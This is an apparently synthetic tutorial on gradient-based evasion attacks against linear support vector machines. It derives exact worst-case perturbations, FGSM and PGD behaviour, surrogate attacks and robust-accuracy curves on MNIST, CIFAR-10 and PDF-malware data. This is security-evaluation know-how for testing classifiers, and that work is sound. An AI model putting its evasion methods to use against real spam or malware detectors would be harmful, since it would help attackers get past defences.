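# Gradient-based evasion of linear support vector machines and the loss of margin at small perturbation budgets

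## What a linear SVM computes and what an attacker may change

A linear support vector machine (SVM) assigns an input to one of two classes according to the sign of a weighted sum of its features. For a greyscale image, the features are pixel brightness values, and training sets one weight for each pixel. Spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors have long used SVMs, and the people who produce the inputs to these systems may want a wrong answer. Someone who knows the weights can change every feature slightly in the direction that moves the weighted sum toward the other class, and the small changes add up. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained classifier but not the classifier itself.

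*Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning (Biggio and Roli, 2017), traces the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer in that game knows everything about the filter and makes the changes that take the least effort to get a message through. Lowd and Meek (2005) thought such full knowledge unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* their spammer probes a linear filter with test messages instead. Gradient attacks on SVMs followed in 2013 with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper reposted four years later. Many papers on deep networks date the subject from 2014, which Biggio and Roli consider a clear mistake.

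### The score and the hinge loss

Write x for the list of d feature values, w for the list of weights and b for a constant offset. The SVM computes the score

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and answers +1 if the score is zero or more, −1 otherwise. The points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, a flat surface (a hyperplane) at right angles to w. If y is the true label, +1 or −1, then the product y g(x) is the signed score. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

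Training chooses w and b by means of the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y g(x)).

An example with a signed score of 3 has a loss of 0, one with 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one with −2, well on the wrong side, has a loss of 3. Being on the right side is therefore not enough for a loss of zero; the signed score has to reach 1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out the standard "soft-margin" training problem, which amounts to minimising

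½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

over all training examples i, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. They write the loss as a "slack" variable for each example, the amount by which its signed score falls short of 1. The regularisation constant C sets the trade between the two terms. A large C makes shortfalls expensive and tolerates big weights, while a small C keeps the weights small at the price of more shortfalls.

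Some software squares the hinge loss. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, used the squared form with C = 5 for its linear SVMs on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). Squaring penalises large shortfalls more heavily but leaves the loss at zero wherever the signed score exceeds 1. The gradient of the loss is also zero there, which can prevent a gradient attack from taking its first step.

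The solution has a form that explains the method's name. The weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples,

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C,

and αᵢ is zero for every example whose signed score exceeds 1. One could delete all of those examples, train again and get the same classifier. The examples with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors. (Usage varies a little: Biggio and colleagues keep the term for examples with a signed score of exactly 1, and give the name "error vectors" to those that fall short.) For an image classifier, w is thus itself a kind of image, a blend of the training pictures that the SVM found hard or borderline.

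### Why a large score need not mean a safe example

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4) and offset b = 0.5 gives the example x = (0.5, 0.25), whose label is +1, a score of 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 10 but doesn't move the boundary or change how any input is classified. Lowd and Meek used this freedom to rescale when they reconstructed a filter's weights from its classifications. They could set one non-zero weight to 1 or −1 and measure the rest relative to it.

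An attacker needs to know how far the example must move to reach the boundary. The straight-line distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Su, Li and Cui (2022) use this formula to derive attacks on linear SVMs in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*. Here ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. After the tenfold rescaling it is 10/50, again 0.2. Scores from two separately trained SVMs therefore don't show which is easier to evade unless one also knows ‖w‖₂ for each.

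The same division gives the training margin. A training example with a signed score of exactly 1 lies 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so minimizing the term ½‖w‖₂² in the training problem favours a wide margin. The 1 in the hinge loss fixes the scale of w during training, so the margin can be calculated from the weights. A test image may fall anywhere, including inside the margin, and with a soft-margin SVM some training images fall inside it too.

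### Choosing among ten classes

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the sign of a single score cannot identify the class. The one-vs-rest scheme trains ten binary SVMs, each separating one class, such as the digit zero, from the other nine. Each SVM has its own weights wₖ and offset bₖ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score gₖ(x). Because only the order of the scores matters, the prediction can be correct even when all ten are negative, and an attack that only pushes the true class's score below zero may not change the prediction.

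The ten SVMs know nothing of each other during training, although the final comparison treats their scores as if they shared a scale. The joint scheme of Crammer and Singer, which Su and colleagues describe, removes this oddity by training all the weight vectors in one problem. It asks that

w_y·x − wₖ·x ≥ 1 − ξ

for every wrong class k, where y now stands for the number of the true class and ξ is the example's slack. One slack covers all nine comparisons, so the highest-scoring wrong class alone determines the loss. The version in their paper has no offsets. Prediction is again by the highest score.

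Both schemes present the attacker with the same problem. The classifier errs when the score of some wrong class k exceeds that of the true class y. The difference g_y(x) − gₖ(x) is a linear score with weights w_y − wₖ and offset b_y − bₖ, so with ten classes the attacker faces nine two-class problems and needs to solve only one. The attacker must cover the shortest of the nine distances from x to the two-class boundaries, each calculated from its own difference of weight vectors.

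### What the attacker knows and wants

Biggio and Roli separate evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. They also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. With perfect knowledge (white-box), the attacker has the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. With limited knowledge (gray-box), the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of classifier but not the weights, and so trains a surrogate classifier on similar data and attacks that, hoping the attack will also work on the target. Black-box attackers use the classifier's answers to their queries, though Biggio and Roli point out that even they must know roughly what the features are. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens.

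Perfect knowledge is the right assumption for a test, even though real attackers may well know less. It gives the worst case, and a defence that works only while the weights stay secret may fail if they leak.

The attacker may also look for either the smallest change that crosses the boundary or the change that lowers the signed score the most within a fixed allowance. Biggio and colleagues prefer the second goal in their evasion paper, since a defender could undo a bare crossing by shifting the decision threshold slightly. How far the score falls below zero doesn't affect the number of errors at a given allowance, because an example counts as an error exactly when its lowest reachable signed score is negative.

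### Budgets, the box and robust accuracy

Call the perturbation δ, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The budget ε is the largest size of δ that the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm that measures size:

- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single feature. Every pixel may move by up to ε, all of them at once.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of squared changes.
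- The 1-norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes. Lowd and Meek used a weighted form of it for spam, with a higher price for changes that damage the sales pitch, such as removing the product's name.

Perturbation budgets measured in different norms are not comparable. A maximum-norm budget of 0.1 on MNIST's 784 pixels permits a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and a 1-norm of up to 78.4.

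The distance to the boundary also depends on the norm. It is the signed score divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest change in score that one unit of budget can produce. The dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, for a maximum-norm budget; ‖w‖₂ for a Euclidean budget; and the largest absolute weight for a 1-norm budget. In the two-feature example, these dual norms are 7, 5 and 4, so the same point lies 0.143, 0.2 or 0.25 from the boundary.

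Pixels also have a valid range, so the box constraint requires 0 ≤ x_f + δ_f ≤ 1 for each feature f. A black pixel cannot get darker, whatever the budget, and if an attack ignores this, the measured damage will be too high. Other fields have similar limits. In their evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues mention features that an attacker can only increase. In PDF malware, their main application, removing content from a file is not feasible.

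Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation allowed by the budget and the box. For two classes this means

y g(x + δ) > 0 for every allowed δ.

Robust accuracy equals ordinary, or clean, accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean data may be less accurate than others under attack. An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

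### FGSM and PGD

Two gradient attacks recur throughout the literature. Both try to raise the loss L(x, y), and both use only the sign of its gradient with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is w, and where the hinge loss is positive, its gradient is −y w. FGSM therefore moves the input to x − ε y sign(w), which changes every feature with a non-zero gradient by the full budget ε, up or down. This formula doesn't keep features within a valid range, so for pixels the attacker clips the result afterwards.

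Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π, the projection, returns the point to the nearest allowed one. With a maximum-norm budget and a box this is easy to do: clip each feature to within ε of its original value, then to the range 0 to 1. Apart from the clipping to the pixel range, FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε from the original input. The 2026 preprint used steps of ε/4, so its PGD needs at least four of them to carry a feature from its starting value to the edge of the budget.

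Mądry and colleagues also run PGD repeatedly from random points within the perturbation budget. They tried 100,000 random starts around each of five images per evaluation set and found that the final losses were very close together. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from neural networks trained with cross-entropy, a smooth loss without the hinge loss's flat region, so it does not automatically apply to SVMs.

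### The same budget on different scales

Interpreting a budget requires knowing the scale of the features. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many experiments divide these values by 255. A budget of 8 grey levels is 8/255, or about 0.031, after this division. Other experiments standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ, which changes a pixel budget of ε to ε/σ. The last column uses σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale as an illustration.

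| Scale 0 to 1 | Scale 0 to 255 | Standardised, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.031 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 1.0 |

If every pixel has its own σ, a uniform budget on the original pixels is no longer uniform after standardising, so an attack that applies one ε to all the standardised features solves a different problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, use a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, and a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where images are preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The CIFAR-10 budget is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

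## Computing the strongest perturbation exactly

A perturbation δ changes the signed score of a linear SVM from y g(x) to

y g(x + δ) = y g(x) + y w·δ.

The attacker cannot change the first term, so they try to make y w·δ as negative as the budget allows. For a linear model this problem has an exact solution that takes a few lines of arithmetic. A tester who knows the weights can therefore calculate the true robust accuracy instead of an upper bound on it.

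### How far the score can fall

Feature f contributes y w_f δ_f to the change in the signed score. If the budget limits the maximum norm, |δ_f| is at most ε, so this contribution is at least −ε|w_f| and the sum over all features is at least −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = −ε‖w‖₁. If we ignore the valid range of pixels for now, the attacker can reach this bound by moving every feature by the full ε, down where y w_f is positive and up where it is negative.

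Hölder's inequality gives the corresponding limit for other norms:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of Σ|δ_f|^p. The Euclidean norm has p = q = 2. The maximum norm is the limiting case p = ∞ with q = 1, and the 1-norm has p = 1 with q = ∞. In each case the q-norm is the dual norm, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines for any norm at all. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the score by at most ε times the dual norm of w.

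The limit is attainable. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the vector at which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Turned into an attack with budget ε, it is

δ_f = −ε y sign(w_f) (|w_f| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1).

With q = 1 the exponent is zero, so only the sign of each weight matters. With q = 2 the perturbation is proportional to the weights. As q grows, the perturbation concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight.

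| Budget norm | Largest fall in signed score | Perturbation that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | ε‖w‖₁ | −ε y sign(w) |
| Euclidean norm | ε‖w‖₂ | −ε y w / ‖w‖₂ |
| 1-norm | ε times the largest absolute weight | all of ε on the feature with that weight |

The lowest signed score within the budget is y g(x) minus ε times the dual norm of the weight vector, and the example stays correctly classified exactly when this score is positive. The budget at which the score reaches zero is the example's threshold, and it equals the example's distance to the boundary in the chosen norm. At the threshold, the predicted class depends on how the software handles a score of zero. Su and colleagues add a small constant to the length of their perturbations so that the example ends up just across the boundary.

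FGSM produces the strongest perturbation under the maximum norm. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this for logistic regression, which uses the same linear score with a different loss. Their model misclassified 1.6% of MNIST threes and sevens, and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same formula from the fact that the predicted probability is monotonic in the score. The choice of loss does not affect the optimum, provided that the loss never falls as the signed score falls. A tester can also use the sign of w directly, which avoids the zero gradient of the hinge loss.

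### A worked example with four features

Take w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1), b = 0 and the input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) with label +1. The score is

0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.30.

The absolute weights add up to 1.1, so the maximum-norm threshold is 0.30/1.1 = 0.273. The Euclidean length of w is √0.39 = 0.6245, which gives a Euclidean threshold of 0.480. The largest absolute weight is 0.5, so the 1-norm threshold is 0.30/0.5 = 0.6, just enough to reduce the first feature from 0.6 to zero.

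| Feature | Weight | Original value | Maximum-norm attack, ε = 0.28 | Euclidean attack, ε = 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.346 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.477 |
| Score | | 0.30 | −0.008 | 0 |

At ε = 0.28, slightly above the maximum-norm threshold, the score is 0.30 − 0.28 × 1.1 = −0.008 and the SVM misclassifies the input. The fourth feature has moved as far as the first, although its weight is only a fifth as large. The attacker loses nothing by moving it that far, because under a maximum-norm budget, changing one feature by less than ε does not allow a larger change to another.

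Four changes of 0.273 have a Euclidean length of 0.545, longer than the 0.480 of the attack that minimises this length. The Euclidean attack moves the first feature by 0.385, which exceeds a maximum-norm budget of 0.28. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) makes the same comparison for logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens. FGSM is the strongest attack there under a maximum-norm budget, but it puts a noisy border a few pixels wide around the digit, where the weights are close to zero but not exactly zero. Following the gradient itself, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, led to nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

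An experiment that attacks an SVM with the best Euclidean perturbation and a neural network with FGSM therefore doesn't compare the two classifiers on equal terms. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) addressed this problem by replacing the sign of the gradient in FGSM with the scaled gradient, so that both attacks had a Euclidean budget.

### When a feature has no room to move

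The input x = (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.4) also has a score of 0.40 − 0.06 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.30. The attacker would have to lower its third feature, which is already 0. The other three absolute weights add up to 0.9, so the maximum-norm threshold rises from 0.273 to 0.30/0.9 = 0.333. At ε = 0.28 the lowest possible score is 0.048, and the SVM still classifies the input correctly. A test that ignored the box would set the third feature to −0.28, obtain a score of −0.008 and count an error that no real image could cause. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, many of the features that the attacker would lower are already 0.

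For the general case, let r_f be the room that feature f has in the harmful direction: x_f if the attacker wants to lower it, 1 − x_f if the attacker wants to raise it. Under a maximum-norm budget the largest fall in the signed score is

D(ε) = Σ |w_f| min(ε, r_f).

Each term involves a single feature, and changing one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move. The strongest perturbation therefore moves each feature by ε or until it reaches the end of its range, whichever comes first. Taking the FGSM step and then clipping to the range 0 to 1 does exactly this, so the attack is still optimal after clipping.

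The threshold is the value of ε at which D(ε) equals the original signed score. D rises in straight segments and becomes less steep each time a feature runs out of room, so one can find the segment containing the threshold by sorting the values r_f. If D levels off before it reaches the signed score, no valid input evades the classifier at any budget. In the second example, the four features have room 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and D can reach 0.70, well above the 0.30 required.

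Clipping does not preserve the Euclidean optimum, because here the features share one budget. With a budget of 0.52, the unclipped perturbation for the second input uses part of its length to lower the third feature. Clipping removes that part without reassigning the length to the other features, leaving a perturbation of length 0.493 and a score of 0.009, still on the correct side. Using the full 0.52 on the other three features brings the score to −0.008. The exact threshold is 0.30/√0.35 = 0.507, but the clipped attack doesn't cross the decision boundary until the budget reaches 0.535. For budgets between those two values, the clipped attack makes the SVM look more robust than it is.

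The remedy is to start from a longer step. The exact solution has the form

δ_f = −y t w_f, cut off where feature f runs out of room,

with one step length t for all features. One raises t until the clipped perturbation has Euclidean length ε or until no useful feature can move any further. This is a search over a single number, and bisection does it quickly.

The strongest perturbation is also simple to compute exactly under a 1-norm budget with box constraints. The attacker changes the feature with the largest absolute weight until that feature reaches its limit, then moves to the next largest, and continues until the budget is used up.

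### Why PGD can only equal FGSM

PGD searches the same set of allowed perturbations as clipped FGSM. On a binary linear model under a maximum-norm budget, clipped FGSM already finds the lowest signed score in that set, so PGD cannot find a lower one. To match it from the original input, PGD needs the number of steps times the step size to be at least ε. A random start can put a feature at the opposite edge of its interval from the one FGSM reaches, and then this product may need to be as large as 2ε.

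Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran both attacks on a logistic regression classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult Income census dataset. The attacks could change six numeric features, such as age and weekly working hours, and clipped them to their range in the training data. All budgets were in standard deviations. PGD started from a random point and took ten steps of ε/5, which add up to 2ε. The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over three different data splits.

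| Budget (standard deviations) | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.08% | 73.08% |
| 0.2 | 68.82% | 68.82% |
| 0.3 | 64.12% | 64.12% |

The attacks also overturned the same share of correct answers to the last reported digit, 14.33% at the largest budget. For a small neural network with 64 hidden units, the shares differed slightly, for example 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD at a budget of 0.3. Rivas and Frank caution that close agreement between two attacks doesn't prove either of them optimal. That is right for the neural network, but for logistic regression the linear argument proves both attacks optimal, and their agreement confirms that the software works as it should.

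The same paper contains a PGD attack that would be weaker than FGSM. During adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples, Rivas and Frank used a budget of 0.3 but took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so, as they point out, no feature could move by more than 0.10. On a linear model, a PGD result weaker than FGSM at the same budget is therefore a sign of a fault in the attack, and the step size is worth checking.

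A single signed gradient step is optimal for a linear score at any ε because the gradient is the same everywhere. When the score is curved, the gradient changes along the step, so the step is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that for a smooth loss, the step is optimal up to an error that shrinks with ε².

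### Solving one problem for each rival class

With ten classes, the tester solves one two-class problem for each rival of the true class y. Without a box, the threshold for rival k is

ε_k = (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / (dual norm of w_y − w_k).

The threshold for the example is the smallest of the nine. For pixels with a maximum-norm budget, the tester replaces this formula with the calculation based on D(ε), again using w_y − w_k in place of w. The tester must compute the room values separately for each rival, because the attack toward one rival may darken a pixel that the attack toward another brightens.

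The class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach. Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, rival A has 0.8 and rival B has 0.5. If the 1-norm of the weight difference is 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the maximum-norm thresholds are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for B. B can be reached with a smaller perturbation even though its score is lower, so an attack that targets only A will miss the strongest perturbation.

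The attacker also can't expect to reach all nine worst cases at once because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, it is usually impossible to align one perturbation with the weight vectors of every class. This doesn't affect the exact calculation, which takes the smallest threshold and never adds up the damage from different rivals.

Su and colleagues solve the Euclidean case for SVMs without offsets. Every boundary then passes through the origin, and the nearest one belongs to the rival class whose weight difference w_y − w_k makes the largest angle with x. On an ordinary laptop, training the ten-class SVM took 36 seconds, and the calculation then took about 3 milliseconds per MNIST image. On CIFAR-10, the nearest rival was often a plausible class. In the six examples they show, airplane became ship, ship became automobile, and the four animals became other animals.

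### The gradient attack of 2013

Earlier work on evasion had dealt with linear classifiers and a limited family of others. Biggio and colleagues wanted an attack for any classifier with a differentiable score, including SVMs with curved boundaries, so their 2013 algorithm moves in steps. It starts at the original malicious sample, which has label +1, and computes the gradient of an objective F. After scaling the gradient to length 1, it takes a step of fixed size in the opposite direction. If the new point lies further from the original than the budget d_max, the algorithm projects it back to the edge of the allowed region, and it repeats these steps until F stops falling appreciably. (The stopping test as printed asks whether F(new) − F(old) is below a small positive constant. Any successful step satisfies that, so an implementation should test the size of the decrease.)

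The objective is the score minus a second term,

F(x) = g(x) − λ × (estimated density of legitimate samples near x).

The density term moves the attack toward regions where legitimate samples are common, which Biggio and colleagues call mimicry. Without this term, gradient descent on a nonlinear score can end in a region of feature space with little training data, where the attack may fail. With λ = 0 and a linear SVM, this problem doesn't arise because the gradient is w everywhere, so each step points the same way.

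Their demonstration on MNIST used a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 100 images to separate threes from sevens. The attack modified one correctly classified three under a 1-norm budget of 5000/255, or about 19.6. That is enough to turn 20 pixels almost completely from black to white, or to change all 784 by an average of 0.025. The attack ran for 500 iterations, each adding 10/255 to the total change, and kept pixel values between 0 and 1. Without mimicry, the score dropped quickly, and the SVM reliably classified the result as a seven although it looked little like one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score dropped more slowly, and the final image was a visible blend of a three and a seven. The demonstration illustrates the method, but it attacked only one digit and so does not give an error rate.

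For PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues did measure evasion rates. They collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and counted how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in each. They randomly split the files in half five times, training on one half and testing on the other. The attack could only add keywords, and its budget was the number it could add. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files would cause a false alarm, then measured how many malicious files evaded detection. With 5 to 10 added keywords, the attack almost always evaded the linear SVM, whatever the value of C.

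For this classifier, the attack finds the exact solution for a 1-norm budget. Biggio and colleagues observed that it raised the keyword count with the most influential weight to its cap of 100 before moving to the next. Their 2014 chapter gives the general rule for whole-number features, which is to change the feature with the largest gradient among those that can still move in the required direction. With a linear score, each addition of the same keyword lowers the score by the same amount, so this greedy choice gives the lowest possible score for a given number of additions. The result for the linear SVM is therefore the worst case for those features and that budget. The collection was small and is now more than a decade old, so the figure of 5 to 10 shouldn't be applied to current detectors.

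Mimicry reduced the success of the attack on the linear SVM, as one would expect, because any departure from the optimal direction wastes part of the perturbation budget.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know the weights. This attacker labelled 100 samples, a fifth as many as in the original training set, with the target classifier's predictions and trained a surrogate SVM on them. Attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the target classifier only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge.

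The linear formula helps to explain why a rough copy can be good enough. Under a maximum-norm budget without a box, an attacker who uses surrogate weights v lowers the true signed score by

ε Σ w_f sign(v_f) = ε (‖w‖₁ − 2 × the sum of |w_f| over features with the wrong sign),

assuming that no weight in v is zero. The sizes of the surrogate's weights don't matter at all. Mistakes are also cheap where the true weight is small, and those are the signs that a surrogate is most likely to get wrong. If the attacker in the four-feature example had the wrong sign for the last weight, −0.1, the fall per unit of budget would be 0.9 instead of 1.1, and the threshold for the first input would rise from 0.273 to 0.333. Under the 1-norm budget of the malware test, the attacker mainly needs to know which few features matter most.

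### One perturbation for many inputs

Ignoring the box constraint, the optimal δ for a binary linear SVM depends only on the example's label. The same perturbation is therefore optimal for every example with label +1, and its negative is optimal for every example with label −1. Su and colleagues use this to derive perturbations that an attacker can compute once and add to many images. For a Euclidean length ξ, the best perturbation against every image that the SVM assigns to the positive class is −ξ w/‖w‖₂. It is as effective on each image as a perturbation of the same length computed for that image alone.

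A universal perturbation δ, which an attacker adds to inputs of both classes, shifts every score by the same amount, w·δ. A downward shift may push positive examples across the boundary, but it only moves negative ones further from it. The fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, therefore cannot exceed the share of the larger class.

Su and colleagues measured this on two pairs of classes. For zeros against ones on MNIST, a universal perturbation of Euclidean length 3 had a fooling rate of 53.66%. That is 1,135 of the 2,115 test images, which is also the number of ones in the MNIST test set. The result is consistent with a perturbation that changed the classification of practically all the ones and none of the zeros. For dogs against trucks on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.5 had a fooling rate of 52.93% on 803 images.

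The paper recommends attacking the larger class, which is right for a long perturbation. For a short one, the better target is the class with more examples within distance ξ of the boundary, which may be the smaller class.

With ten classes the limit is much weaker. The attacker can raise the score of one class l above all the others, which changes the prediction for every image the SVM had not already assigned to l. Choosing the class with the fewest assigned images gives a ceiling of 1 minus the fraction of images assigned to it, or roughly 90% when the classes are about equally common. Su and colleagues use ξ w_l/‖w_l‖₂ as an approximate solution. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 1 changed 90.48% of predictions. On CIFAR-10, with an SVM trained on only 5,000 images, a perturbation of length 0.5 changed 89.60%.

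For a perturbation aimed at one of the ten classes, the paper moves all images of that class toward the rival class that is nearest for the largest number of them. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't always fool the most images for a given perturbation length. Most images may be nearest to rival A but still too far away to reach it, while a minority is close enough to reach rival B easily.

All these formulas leave out the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. When the attacker clips the perturbed images to this range, a shared perturbation loses more of its effect on some images than on others. Under a maximum-norm budget, the attacker can still find the exact optimum for each image with label +1 by adding −ε sign(w) and clipping the result.

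## From one score to an accuracy curve: how the margin collapses

The strongest maximum-norm perturbation of size ε lowers the signed score of a binary linear SVM by ε‖w‖₁. As long as no feature reaches the limit of its allowed range, the reduction is the same for every example, whether its classification was confident or borderline. Attacking a whole test set then shifts the histogram of signed scores left by ε‖w‖₁ without changing its shape, and every example whose score has dropped below zero is misclassified.

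"Margin collapse" is used here descriptively, not as a standard term, to mean that most signed scores fall below zero within a narrow range of small budgets. The attack moves only the inputs, so the decision boundary and the training margin, 1/‖w‖₂, do not change.

An example survives every budget smaller than its distance to the boundary, which gives, for the whole test set,

robust accuracy at ε = share of test examples whose distance to the boundary exceeds ε.

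Misclassified examples have a negative distance here, so they never count as correct. Computing the distances in one pass over the test set and sorting them gives the exact accuracy at every budget without running an attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a robustness curve, which plots robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, as a function of ε. It also defines a margin curve, which counts every example whose prediction the attacker can change, whether or not that prediction was right. The margin curve starts at zero and the robustness curve starts at the clean error, so readers need to know which one a published plot shows.

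Under the box constraint, some pixels cannot change by the full ε without leaving the allowed range. This reduces the shift more for some images than for others, so the histogram changes shape as it moves. The accuracy curve lies to the right of the unconstrained curve or coincides with it. The accuracy at ε is still the share of examples whose threshold exceeds ε. This also holds with ten classes.

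### A curve from five test points

An SVM for MNIST images has 784 weights, one for each pixel. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, then ‖w‖₁ = 784 × 0.02 = 15.68. Suppose five correctly classified test points have signed scores of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. If we ignore the box, they fail at budgets of 0.013, 0.038, 0.070, 0.115 and 0.166.

| Budget ε | Shift ε‖w‖₁ | Signed scores after the attack | Robust accuracy |
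|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20, 0.60, 1.10, 1.80, 2.60 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.94, 1.64, 2.44 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.470 | −0.27, 0.13, 0.63, 1.33, 2.13 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.784 | −0.58, −0.18, 0.32, 1.02, 1.82 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 1.568 | −1.37, −0.97, −0.47, 0.23, 1.03 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 2.352 | −2.15, −1.75, −1.25, −0.55, 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 3.136 | −2.94, −2.54, −2.04, −1.34, −0.54 | 0% |

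The breakdown point is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half of clean accuracy. Here, accuracy drops from 60% to 40% when the third point fails, so the breakdown point is 0.070, or about 18 grey levels out of 255. This is the median distance among the correctly classified examples, because half of them have failed by then.

Adding a sixth point that the SVM already misclassifies lowers the clean accuracy to 83% but leaves the breakdown point at 0.070. With a fixed cut-off of 50% accuracy, the breakdown point would instead be 0.038. The halfway rule allows comparisons between classifiers with different clean accuracies but hides those differences, so a report should also give the clean accuracy.

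Accuracy in the table falls to zero, while guessing would get about half of a balanced two-class test set right. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attacker who knows the weights pushes each example toward the wrong answer.

### Why some curves fall off a cliff

With many test points, the steps merge into a smooth curve whose downward slope at ε is the density of distances at ε. Where many examples lie at nearly the same distance, a small increase in the budget turns all of them into errors. Suppose the five signed scores had been 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20. The breakdown point would still be 0.070, but accuracy would be 100% up to a budget of 0.063 and zero from 0.077.

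A toy problem that Göpfert and colleagues take from Tsipras and colleagues shows how such bunching can arise. One feature equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is weakly informative and follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. A linear classifier that averages the d weak features has ‖w‖₁ = 1, so its distances follow a normal distribution with mean η and standard deviation 1/√d.

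With η = 0.1 the accuracies come out as follows, in units of the features' standard deviation:

| Budget | 784 weak features | 3,136 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 91.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 8.1% | 0.3% |

Quadrupling the number of weak features improves clean accuracy but leaves the breakdown point at 0.1 and makes accuracy fall twice as steeply. The fall is steeper because averaging over more features cancels more of the random variation between examples, so fewer examples have distances well above the mean. A classifier that uses only the strong feature may have a lower clean accuracy, p, but it keeps that accuracy at every budget below 1 and then loses all of it at once.

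Accuracy curves with different slopes can cross, so comparing two SVMs at a single budget is risky. At a budget of 0.06, the SVM with bunched scores classifies all five points correctly, while the SVM with spread scores gets only three right. At 0.08, the SVM with bunched scores gets none right and the other still gets two.

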